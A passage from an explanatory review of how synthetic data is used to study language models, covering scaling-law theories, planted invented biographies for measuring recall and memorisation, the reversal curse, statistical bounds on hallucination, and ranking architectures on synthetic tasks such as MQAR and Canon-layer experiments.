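so the predicted exponent is α = γ/(2β). In the example grammar, doubling the context takes 64 times as much data and eventually divides the loss above the floor by 4. The formula gives an exponent of 2/(2 × 3) = 1/3, the same as Cagnetta and Wyart had derived directly for that grammar.

Both constants in the final formula come from the text being studied, so the formula requires no synthetic data. The idea that sampling noise limits the usable context came from the synthetic grammar. Researchers can also test the assumptions on the grammar, where they can change γ and β separately. They can compute the lowest possible loss too, as *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) does with an exact procedure for passing probabilities through the tree.

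For β, Cagnetta and colleagues counted how often each pair of tokens occurs at each distance and measured the strongest pattern in the resulting table. They could not get γ by counting, because most long contexts occur only once. They trained models on large samples and measured how the loss fell with the number of preceding tokens. Different architectures gave consistent values. They then compared the predicted exponents with the losses of GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on different amounts of text:

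| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted α | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed α, five smallest datasets (95% interval) | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Observed α, all datasets in the fit (95% interval) | 0.149–0.175 (12 sizes) | 0.147–0.161 (8 sizes) |

A second test used the loss at each position separately. A token with 50 predecessors and a token with five have quite different loss curves. The theory predicts that the curves for different numbers of predecessors, *n*, will coincide if the amount of data is divided by *n*<sup>2β</sup> and the loss is multiplied by *n*<sup>γ</sup>. They did for the GPT-2-style models on both datasets, and the match became visibly worse when Cagnetta and colleagues moved β outside its margin of error. This is stronger evidence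 than the match in α, because the same two constants, β and γ, align a whole family of curves.

The one exception was a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves coincided best with β around 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. With β at 0.65, the formula gives an exponent of 0.25, but the model's actual exponent was compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues leave this unexplained.

The prediction has no constants fitted to the loss curves it predicts, which is rare in this field, but it did involve some choices. On WikiText, the correlations follow two power laws, and Cagnetta and colleagues used the one for distances up to about 32 tokens because the usable context fell in that range. Their central value of γ for WikiText comes from only three points. Since γ is estimated from the losses of trained models, the formula predicts how loss changes with data partly from how loss changes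 with context length.

The formula describes loss above the floor, but the fits for both γ and the observed α use the raw loss, as if the floor were zero. The predicted and observed exponents can still be compared, because the raw slopes should also differ by a factor of 2β if a model's loss equals *H<sub>n</sub>* at its usable context. However, 0.185 can't be compared directly with exponents from fits that include a floor. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent for model size in Pythia. Leaving it out might also explain why the observed exponent for TinyStories drifts downwards as larger datasets are added to the fit, although context windows that are too short would have the same effect.

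### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that a model quickly learns to use the tokens within its reach. If the loss from using those tokens poorly shrinks as *D*<sup>−δ</sup>, the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β), so a model that learns slowly would do worse than the formula predicts. Shallow networks are an example, since they fail to learn even simple synthetic grammars efficiently.

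Cagnetta and colleagues checked this assumption for a GPT-2-style model on TinyStories. They used tokens with up to 12 predecessors and datasets at least ten times larger than needed to detect the relevant correlations, so any further fall in loss had to come from better use of context whose correlations were already detectable. The loss fell faster than *D*<sup>−0.185</sup> at every position, as the assumption requires. But this fit included a floor, chosen to make the loss above it as close as possible to a power law, while the 0.185 comes from fits without one. Including a floor tends to raise the exponent, so the margin is less secure than it looks.

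A learner could also do better than the formula predicts. On the random hierarchy model, convolutional networks trained to predict the last token can outperform transformers, because they apply the same operation at every position and so can pool evidence from the whole sentence. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that undiscovered architectures may have larger exponents on natural language too.

The other main assumption is that only the amount of data limits the model's performance. The TinyStories models had about 98 million parameters, and slightly larger ones did no better. For WikiText, the team also tried models with 274 million and 600 million parameters. They trained the GPT-2-style models on the same text between 8 and 20 times and kept the settings with the lowest loss. Large language models are mostly trained on a single pass through far more text, so the experiments differ from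 that training in how often they repeat the text as well as in scale.

Even with the largest datasets, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens. If the WikiText constants held, a thousand times more data would extend it about 39-fold, from 30 tokens to roughly 1,200. But the correlations in WikiText already decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the same β is unlikely to hold that far. Current models have context windows of 100,000 tokens or more, and nobody knows whether the limit on usable context still determines their loss.

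### Other explanations of the same curve

A power law in the loss is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, because several quite different synthetic datasets produce one. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn separate skills, the most common first. Suppose the *k*-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to *k*<sup>−(*a*+1)</sup>. Once a model has learned the first *n* skills, the total frequency of the skills it lacks is proportional to *n*<sup>−*a*</sup>. If each skill takes up the same number of weights, the exponent for model size is *a*. If learning each skill takes the same number of examples of that skill, *n* grows as *D*<sup>1/(*a*+1)</sup>, where *D* is the total number of training examples, and the exponent for data is *a*/(*a* + 1).

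The synthetic dataset had 500 subtasks. In each one, the network had to decide whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. With *a* = 0.4, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.29. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, and the average loss fell smoothly along a power law.

The evidence from real text is much weaker. The loss of the Pythia models fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083, so the frequencies of skills should fall with a slope of −1.083. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how each would change the weights of the smallest model, and treated each group as a skill. The group sizes had a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The fit that gave 0.083 also left out the loss floor, so the expected slope is uncertain too.

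The relation between the exponents for model size and data gives a better test. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the losses of DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla models and got exponents of 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data. Given 0.35 for model size, the skills theory predicts 0.26 for data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

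Barkeshli and colleagues also removed power laws from the data. Their generator treats about 8,000 tokens as nodes, joins them at random with about 50,000 links, then walks from node to node, choosing among the available links with equal probability. Loss still followed a power law, with an average data exponent of 0.75. A program that only counted the transitions would have an exponent of 1, since the squared error of an estimated probability shrinks in proportion to 1/*D*.

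The next token in such a walk depends only on the current one, so more data can't improve predictions by letting the model use longer contexts. The model has to learn a large table of probabilities, and the exponent is δ in the terms of Cagnetta's theory. Barkeshli and colleagues then used data that was progressively closer to natural language. The average data exponent was 0.55 for sequences generated from the frequencies of word pairs in web text, 0.47 and 0.46 for text from one-layer and two-layer transformers, and 0.41 for the web text itself. Exponents varied by 0.05 to 0.09 between model sizes, so only the overall decline is clear. Learning a table may well account for part of the loss on real text too.

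Another explanation concerns the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, start from the fact that models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. When many directions share *w* dimensions, their squared overlaps are about 1/*w*, and the loss from interference falls at the same rate. In a small synthetic model, this held for many distributions of feature frequency. In four families of language models, the measured exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. This result is about width, and Liu and colleagues did not study dataset size, so it does not compete directly with Cagnetta's formula. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, also derived curves for width, using a model that predicts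 each token only from the one before it. The curves closely matched experiments on natural text as well.

The most direct rival came in 2026. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the data exponent is about 1/3 for almost any text. The cause, in their view, is the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. To become nearly certain of a token, a model has to make the differences between its scores large. Let *g* be the overall size of the scores. When *g* is large, most of the remaining loss comes from cases where the top two scores are almost tied, and the share of such cases is proportional to 1/*g*. Gradient descent increases *g* at a rate given by the slope of the loss:

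$$L \propto \frac{1}{g}, \qquad \frac{dg}{d\tau} \propto \frac{1}{g^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad g \propto \tau^{1/3}, \quad L \propto \tau^{-1/3}$$

τ is training time, which is proportional to the amount of data if the model reads all of it once. The original fit for Chinchilla gave a data exponent of 0.28, and a later fit gave 0.37. Liu and Gore point out that both are close to 1/3. That agreement alone can't establish the cause, since the example grammar with *v* = 32 and *m* = 8 has an exponent of exactly 1/3 for an unrelated reason.

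### Observations that would separate them

Limiting the context is the most specific test of Cagnetta's theory. None of the other explanations links the point at which the loss levels off to the correlations between distant tokens, so the results on Shakespeare, Wikipedia and TinyStories support the theory. They show that sampling noise limits the usable context in small models, but something else could still determine the exponent in large ones.

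Comparing different texts should separate Cagnetta's formula from the softmax theory. The formula predicts different exponents for TinyStories and WikiText, and the observed exponents did differ, but those fits left out the floor. A true exponent of 1/3 would appear as 0.185 if the floor made up about 45% of the loss, and as 0.141 if it made up about 58%. Fits that include a floor, over a wide range of data sizes, would show whether the difference is real, though Barkeshli and colleagues warn that such fits are sensitive to the range chosen.

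Researchers can also test the softmax theory inside the models, where it predicts that the scores grow as τ<sup>1/3</sup>. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, found roughly this growth in some of Pythia's attention heads late in training, but not in the output layer. They had shown with small synthetic models that a single softmax anywhere in a network is enough to slow the whole loss to the same one-third rate. Neither the skills theory nor Cagnetta's predicts that the scores grow this way, though such growth could occur alongside either mechanism.

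A synthetic dataset can separate skills from hierarchy, which are hard to vary independently in real text. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) gives the expansions in the random hierarchy model frequencies that follow a power law. If each expansion were a skill, changing that power law should change the data exponent. But for next-token prediction, the derived exponent depends only on the hierarchy. Power-law frequencies therefore need not determine the exponent, though this result doesn't establish whether real text behaves like this grammar.

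Repeated text provides another test, and the result matters to developers who are running out of new text. In Cagnetta's theory, rereading the same text doesn't reduce its sampling noise, so only new text can extend the usable context. Liu and Gore argue that pretraining is limited by the number of steps, and that further passes could keep lowering the loss once the dataset is large and varied enough. The TinyStories and WikiText models had many passes and still improved with new text, but those datasets may be too small to meet Liu and Gore's condition. A decisive experiment would be to train large models for the same number of steps on new and on repeated text, and check whether the gap between them grows as the formula predicts.

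## Planting invented facts to predict recall and fabrication

A scaling law predicts a model's average loss, but not which facts the model will get right. To study that, researchers plant invented facts in the training text. A generator invents people, gives each one a random birth date, university and employer, and writes these into sentences. The researcher decides how often each fact appears and in how many wordings, trains a model on the text, and then asks it questions. Because the people are invented, a right answer must come from the planted text or from luck, and the researcher can trace every wrong answer to the sentences that should have taught the right one. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet et al., 2025) points out that the questions also test recall rather than reasoning, because no fact follows from the others.

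### One wording or several

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people with six attributes each. Each biography had six sentences, each based on one of about 50 templates. They trained a GPT-2-type model with 124 million parameters on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people. They tested it on questions about the other half, who had appeared in the biographies but not in the fine-tuning questions.

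| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One wording, standard sentence order | 9.7% |
| One wording, one shuffled order | 4.4% |
| One wording, five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, shuffled orders | 96.6% |

The model in the top row had memorised its text. Given the start of a biography, it predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. But the employer always came after the name, birth date, birth city, university and major, so the model could learn to predict it from all five together, whereas a question supplies only the name. Birth dates came straight after the name, and the model answered 33% of the questions about them correctly.

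To check this explanation, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read attributes from the model's internal activity partway through a biography. With one fixed biography per person, the classifier identified the employer barely better than chance until just before the text named it. With five shuffled wordings per person, it identified the employer almost perfectly before the text had given any attribute.

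When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into pretraining instead of saving them for fine-tuning, accuracy was 86.6% even with one biography per person. When only some people had varied biographies, accuracy also rose for the others. Web text covers many subjects in many wordings, so a model trained on it should depend less on the rewording of any single fact than a model trained only on biographies.

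### Rephrased web text

Allen-Zhu and Li recommended that developers use small models to rewrite pretraining text. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) did this on a large scale, following earlier work on rephrasing web pages. Models wrote 1.9 trillion of the dataset's 6.3 trillion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the dataset's high-quality subset scored 59.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, compared with 53.4% for one trained with DCLM, a filtered but unrephrased corpus. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) compares model designs by training them on Nemotron-CC, and calls its rewriting an application of the biography result.

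Most of that gain probably had other causes, because Su and colleagues also changed how they extracted and filtered the text. In a narrower comparison, they replaced four of eight repetitions of the best documents with rewritten versions. The average score over ten benchmarks rose from 55.8% to 56.7%, while the MMLU score rose only from 53.4% to 53.6%. Rewriting low-quality documents raised the average from 52.5% to 54.0% but lowered the MMLU score by about a point.

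The rewriting also changed more than the wording. The generated text in the high-quality subset is all questions and answers, which resembles the experiment that mixed questions into pretraining. Format also matters in *OptiSelect* (2026), where more rephrased text gave small models trained on selected data no further gains on completion tasks. Rewriting a poor web page also removes errors and clutter, and *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares one such method to aggressive filtering.

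*BeyondWeb* (2025) comes closer to separating variety from quality. Adding rewritten versions of good documents already in the training mix gave an average score of 49.2%, while adding rewritten versions of poorer documents gave 48.6%. Rewording familiar material worked slightly better than adding new material, but the new material came from lower-quality documents.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, tested wording directly. They took 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were too recent for the OLMo 2 models to have seen. They inserted these into 100 consecutive training batches, filled the rest of each batch with ordinary text, and gave every version of the experiment the same number of tokens about the documents. In the setting closest to real pretraining, they resumed the original training of a 7-billion-parameter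 model with 1,024 sequences per batch:

| Inserted text | Factual questions | Questions needing inference |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the experiment) | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| The same, plus blogs, textbook chapters and Q&As | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Only blogs, textbook chapters and Q&As | 42.3% | 50.9% |

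Paraphrasing the material made almost no difference, but explaining it in other forms clearly helped. The explanations contained the exact target phrases less often than the originals did, so leaked answers are unlikely to have caused the improvement.

With small batches, paraphrasing did help models of 7 billion parameters or more. In one test with 64 sequences per batch, repeating the original text improved performance for about 20 exposures and then reduced it, while paraphrases kept improving it for about 40. Lee and colleagues suggest that large batches prevent this overfitting by mixing in more ordinary text. This could also explain why Allen-Zhu and Li, who used batches of 96, got different results from Chang and colleagues, who used batches of 2,048 and reported in 2024 that paraphrasing made models learn facts less well.

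The broad prediction that varied presentation helps has therefore carried over, at least in a test of 100 training steps. Whether the narrower claim about rewording holds depends on batch size, which the biography experiments did not vary.

### How many bits a parameter holds

Invented facts also have a known information content, so researchers can measure how much a model stores. In Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), a further part of *Physics of Language Models*, each person has one of 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. These give about 2.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> combinations, or 47.6 bits per person. The names come from a pool of 160 million, so a list of 100,000 names adds about log<sub>2</sub>(160,000,000/100,000) = 10.6 bits per person. A model that stores all 100,000 names and their attributes therefore holds about 5.8 million bits.

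For a model with imperfect knowledge, they subtract the loss that remains:

$$\text{bits stored} \approx N\,\big[\log_2 N_0 - \ell_{\text{name}} + 47.6 - \ell_{\text{value}}\big]$$

Here *N* is the number of people, *N*<sub>0</sub> is the size of the name pool, and the two ℓ terms are the model's losses, in bits, on a whole name and on all of a person's attributes. A perfect model has no loss on the attributes, but its loss on names is still log<sub>2</sub> *N*, because any of the *N* people could come next.

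When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. At that rate, the 100,000 biographies fit into about 3 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li inferred that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimated to be more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

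*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random tokens instead of biographies. A string of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 contains exactly 704 bits, and it has no pattern to learn, so a model can only get its loss below that by memorizing the string. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the measurement and extended it to LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels.

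| Measurement | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, biographies seen 1,000 times | 2.0–2.3 |
| Morris and colleagues, random tokens, 16-bit training | 3.5 |
| Morris and colleagues, random tokens, 32-bit training | 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, random tokens, all weights trained | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, random tokens, LoRA adapters | 2.0–3.4 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.78 |

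So the figure of 2 bits per parameter depends on the setup. It counts only the biographical facts, although the model also has to use some of its weights for English sentences. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the same model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000. Adapters in MLP layers also stored about 50% more than adapters of nearly the same size in attention layers. In both Allen-Zhu and Li's result and the later work, storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters when the setup stays the same.

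Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, looked for this relationship in real models. The test has 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Part of this fit comes from Li dropping questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. The test also doesn't measure bits, so it can't distinguish 2 bits per parameter from 4.

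A more specific prediction, about mixture-of-experts models, held up better. These models use only some of their weights for any one token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model using 8.8% of its parameters at a time lost only a factor of 1.3 in knowledge capacity. Total size should therefore predict knowledge better than active size. In Li's data, total size accounted for 67% of the variation in knowledge, compared with 41% for active size.

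### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts that linked a name to a description, such as the director of a film that doesn't exist. When the training sentences gave the description first, the model could supply the name for 96.7% of new phrasings of the description. When they gave the name first, the model could almost never supply it from the description, and it gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Training on 30 wordings of each fact didn't help, because they all kept the same order.

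The check on real facts used celebrities and their parents. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This gap is in the same direction as the synthetic result. However, people write about Tom Cruise's mother mostly in articles about Tom Cruise, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text. A difference in frequency could produce some of the gap.

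The training loss may explain the reversal curse. A sentence that runs from A to B trains the model to predict B after A, but not A after B. The biography experiments fit this account, because those models could also retrieve a fact only from cues that had come before it in training. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly reduced the problem without changing the transformer, by training models on both ordinary text and reversed copies that kept names intact.

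The failure is also narrower than a general inability to infer "B is A" from "A is B", because models can do this when "A is B" is in the prompt. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuned models could also use a reversed fact when a multiple-choice question showed them both names. They could not retrieve the missing name from their weights.

### Why a calibrated model makes things up

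A model that can't retrieve a fact may invent one. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived a minimum rate of fabrication from the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

Suppose the training text contains 10,000 mentions of facts, and 2,000 of the facts appear only once. If we hide one mention at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the text is 2,000/10,000 = 20%. By the same reasoning, the next mention that anyone writes has about a 20% chance of stating a fact that the training text doesn't contain. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

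A calibrated model's probabilities match real frequencies: statements that it considers equally likely turn up, on average, as often as it predicts. Such a model has to reserve about 20% of its probability for statements it has not read. If the facts are arbitrary, it can't tell which of those statements are true. With birthdays, there are 364 false dates for every true one, so a model that spreads the 20% evenly puts 19.9% on falsehoods. The general bound is roughly

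$$\text{fabrication rate} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{facts seen once}}{\text{fact mentions}} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small error terms}$$

The error terms shrink as the training text grows and as false statements outnumber true ones. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, since the true probabilities give the lowest loss. A model that only repeated statements from its training text would never fabricate, but it would be badly calibrated, because it would assign 100% of its probability to statements that make up only 80% of what people write.

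*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the bound. Miao and Kearns varied the share of facts that appeared only once by drawing facts from distributions with different shapes. In simple word-counting models and small fine-tuned transformers, fabrication rose with that share. They then deliberately made the models miscalibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut fabrication by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The bound allows for this drop, because more miscalibration lowers the minimum fabrication rate. The drop is better support for the bound than the rise alone, since almost any theory would predict more errors on rarer facts.

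The bound is harder to apply to a chatbot. It assumes that facts have no pattern, but a surname often gives a clue to nationality. It also describes a model that produces statements freely, whereas a chatbot answers questions and can decline to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) addressed the second problem by relating the errors a model makes when generating answers to those it would make when judging whether a given answer is valid. If 20% of birthdays appear once in the training text, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

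They don't think later training has to leave this rate unchanged. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than declining. If a wrong answer lost three points, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points, and declining would score better.

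OpenAI's figures from 2025 support this part of the argument. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. The two models had almost the same recall but fabricated at very different rates, so the share of once-seen facts can't by itself predict how often a chatbot fabricates. For a model fresh from pretraining, a direct test would require counting the facts that occur only once in a web corpus, which is hard because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

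### When facts are learned

The generator also determines the loss of a model that has learned the possible answers but not which person each belongs to. With 300 equally likely universities, this loss is ln 300 = 5.70 nats per university name. Zucchet and colleagues found that models trained on invented biographies first learn these general statistics, then plateau at about this loss for a long time before they start to recall facts about individuals. During the plateau, the models build the attention circuits that carry information from a person's name to the position where the model predicts an attribute. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others.

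During the stage of training when the models learned to recall facts about people in the data, they also began to confidently fabricate facts about people who weren't in it. Fine-tuning the models on new people quickly damaged their knowledge of the original ones.

Real training text contains far more than biographies. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with web text. When the share of biographies was below a threshold, the model learned almost none of them, even with long training. Just above the threshold, it learned most of them. Increasing the model's size produced a similar jump in how many it learned. The researchers' explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses that capacity where doing so lowers the loss most. If biographies are a small enough part of the mix, using all of the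 capacity for web text lowers the loss more.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity experiments, a model that saw each useful fact 100 times stored about 20 times less when seven-eighths of its training tokens were junk than when it trained on the useful facts alone. Even with 1,000 exposures, the model trained with junk stored 1.3 times less than the junk-free model had stored after 100. Putting a special token in front of the useful text, much like a website's name at the top of a page, cut the shortfall at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Predicting recall therefore requires accounting for the rest of the training mix as well as the number of exposures.

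Unlike many real facts, invented facts are also entirely new to the model. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 800 medical terms and their official codes. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model for each code 50 times with random sampling and counted a pair as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right. The model learned these pairs after an average of 2.9 passes through the data, compared with 11.4 for the others. Experiments with invented biographies may therefore overestimate how many exposures a model needs to learn facts it has already partly learned.

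Their results on forgetting agree with the biography experiments. In a second set of terms, from genetics, the model could recall 43 codes before fine-tuning. It was more likely to forget those missing from the fine-tuning data than those included. Of 379 other codes that it could not recall beforehand and that were also missing from the fine-tuning data, it recalled 5.8% afterward, more often where it had latent knowledge. In these cases, fine-tuning may have made an existing memory easier to retrieve, which can't happen with facts about an invented person.

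## Ranking model designs on small synthetic tasks and checking at full scale

In the experiments with invented biographies, researchers mostly kept the network's design fixed and varied the training text. They can also keep the text fixed and vary the design to see which design learns a skill best. This is rarely affordable at full size. One training run of an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens costs about $100,000, and a fair comparison needs several runs per design because chance and training settings also affect the score. So researchers train small networks on synthetic tasks, rank the designs, and predict that large models trained on real text will rank the same way.

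Most of these comparisons are between the transformer and designs that need less computation for long inputs. The transformer's attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of the input quadruples the computation. Linear models, such as Mamba, store the input in a memory of fixed size, so the computation only doubles, but they may lose details.

### From recall tasks to language-model loss

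One of the synthetic tasks was associative recall, which means looking up a symbol's partner. The usual version had a single query at the end of each sequence. Gated convolutions are an alternative to attention that takes less compute and combines earlier tokens in a pattern fixed by training. They solved the task perfectly, which suggested that they would match attention on real text.

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 language models and found that the best gated convolutions were up to 2.1 points of perplexity worse than attention. To find where the gap came from, they picked out tokens that a model can predict by looking back at earlier text. For example, once "Hakuna Matata" has appeared in a text, a second "Hakuna" makes "Matata" easy to predict. Such tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the gap on average.

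The synthetic task had been too easy to show this weakness. Arora and colleagues replaced it with multi-query associative recall (MQAR), in which a model must recall many partners at varying positions, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens instead of a few dozen. Attention solved MQAR with 64 numbers per token at every sequence length they tried. Gated convolutions needed at least as many numbers per token as there were tokens in the sequence.

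MQAR was designed to reproduce a known gap, so its agreement with real text is not a successful prediction. The next experiment was a better test. If poor recall causes the gap, a convolutional model should catch up when given attention only at tokens that have occurred before. In a model with about 360 million parameters, this closed 85% of the gap on the recall tokens, while attention at random positions did not help.

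In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the overall loss of model designs from their scores on small synthetic tasks. They tested 21 small designs on six tasks: three forms of recall, selective copying, compressing a sequence into one token, and memorising fixed pairs. They also trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For successive improvements to Hyena, a gated convolution, higher average task scores went with lower perplexity at every computing budget. The relation was noisier across different families of design. Scores on the memorisation task had no relation to perplexity, perhaps because all the designs scored about the same.

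The ranking on real text also depended on how the text was split. When Poli and colleagues trained on single bytes instead of larger tokens, the transformer did worse than every alternative they tried. A single ranking on synthetic tasks therefore cannot match the rankings for both kinds of input.

Training settings can also change a ranking on synthetic tasks. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) reports that choosing the learning rate more carefully drastically improved recurrent models' MQAR scores, and could decide whether Mamba solved the task. The standard version of MQAR has also become too easy to separate some models. In *Voltic* (2026), seven models scored above 99.8% on it. MQAR is still a common first check. *Memory by Design* (2026) tested a new recurrent layer on MQAR, where it did well, and then on Arora's measure of recall on real text, where it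 beat its matching baselines but attention scored highest.

### Canon layers and five skills

Allen-Zhu considered associative recall too shallow to rank designs, and built five harder tasks for Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025). The main result was that most designs lacked a way to pass information between neighbouring tokens using little compute.

Recall itself shows the problem. To continue the sequence "A B … A" with "B", a transformer normally uses two attention layers. The first copies information about A to the position of B, and the second finds that position when A returns. The copying moves information by a single token, yet attention searches the whole input to do it. A Canon layer does the copying directly:

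$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

Here *h<sub>t</sub>* is the list of numbers that the network holds for token *t*, the *w*'s are lists of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The result is the original list plus a weighted sum of the lists for the current token and the three before it. Allen-Zhu inserted Canon layers at up to four points in every layer of the network, which increased the parameter count of even a small model by less than 0.5%. Several linear models already contained such short convolutions. Allen-Zhu newly claimed that they matter more than the elaborate mechanisms around them and also help elsewhere in the network.

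The comparison covered the transformer and three linear models. Gated linear attention (GLA) adds each new item to its memory while older contents fade. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) first looks up what its memory already holds for an item and writes only the correction. Mamba2 is a later version of Mamba. The table shows how they ranked once all four had Canon layers:

| Task | What the model must do | Ranking with Canon |
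|---|---|---|
| Depo | Follow a chain of links (A to B, B to C) for up to 16 steps | Transformer far ahead |
| Brevo | List everything an item depends on, in a valid order | Mamba2 last, the others close |
| Capo | Memorise invented biographies seen 100 times each | Linear models store about 40% more |
| Mano | Evaluate nested arithmetic, keeping remainders after division by 23 | GLA last, the others close |
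| Lano | Produce long sentences that obey an ambiguous grammar | Transformer ahead |

The networks had fewer than 100 million parameters and could not write out intermediate steps. Canon layers let the transformer follow chains two to four times as long and handle arithmetic expressions about 30% longer. These gains are too large to be explained by saving one attention layer. When Allen-Zhu put Canon layers only in the first block of the network, most of the gain on Depo disappeared. The proposed explanation is that Canon layers speed up learning, because a model learns longer chains by building on shorter ones. Every design had the same fixed training budget, so the rankings measure how fast a design learns a skill and don't show whether it could eventually learn it.

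The first check on real text was inconclusive. Allen-Zhu trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, a typical scale for academic studies. Canon layers raised a basic version of GLA to the level of Mamba2 and GDN but gave the standard transformer no clear gain. Changing only the random seed moved some benchmark scores by 4 points or more, enough to hide a modest improvement.

### Sixty-four large runs

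For Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu trained 16 transformers and 48 linear models from scratch, with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Training used 1 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, the partly rephrased web dataset, or 2 trillion in some of the smallest runs. Each design was trained at two or three learning rates, with and without Canon layers.

The linear models in these runs were not quite the published ones. GLA5 and GDN2 are versions of GLA and GDN with a much smaller output gate, the part that rescales what comes out of memory, and Allen-Zhu used the saved parameters elsewhere in the same layer. The Mamba2 models had half the usual number of Mamba2 layers, with MLPs in place of the rest, so that all three linear designs had equal memory. These are the average scores on 13 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense after 1 trillion tokens, without and with Canon:

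| Design | 1.3 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7 → 58.9 | 62.3 → 63.8 | 66.9 → 67.7 |
| GLA5 | 56.9 → 59.7 | 63.0 → 64.2 | 67.6 → 68.0 |
| GDN2 | 58.0 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Mamba2 | 58.1 → 58.1 | 62.4 → 63.6 | 67.3 → 67.2 |

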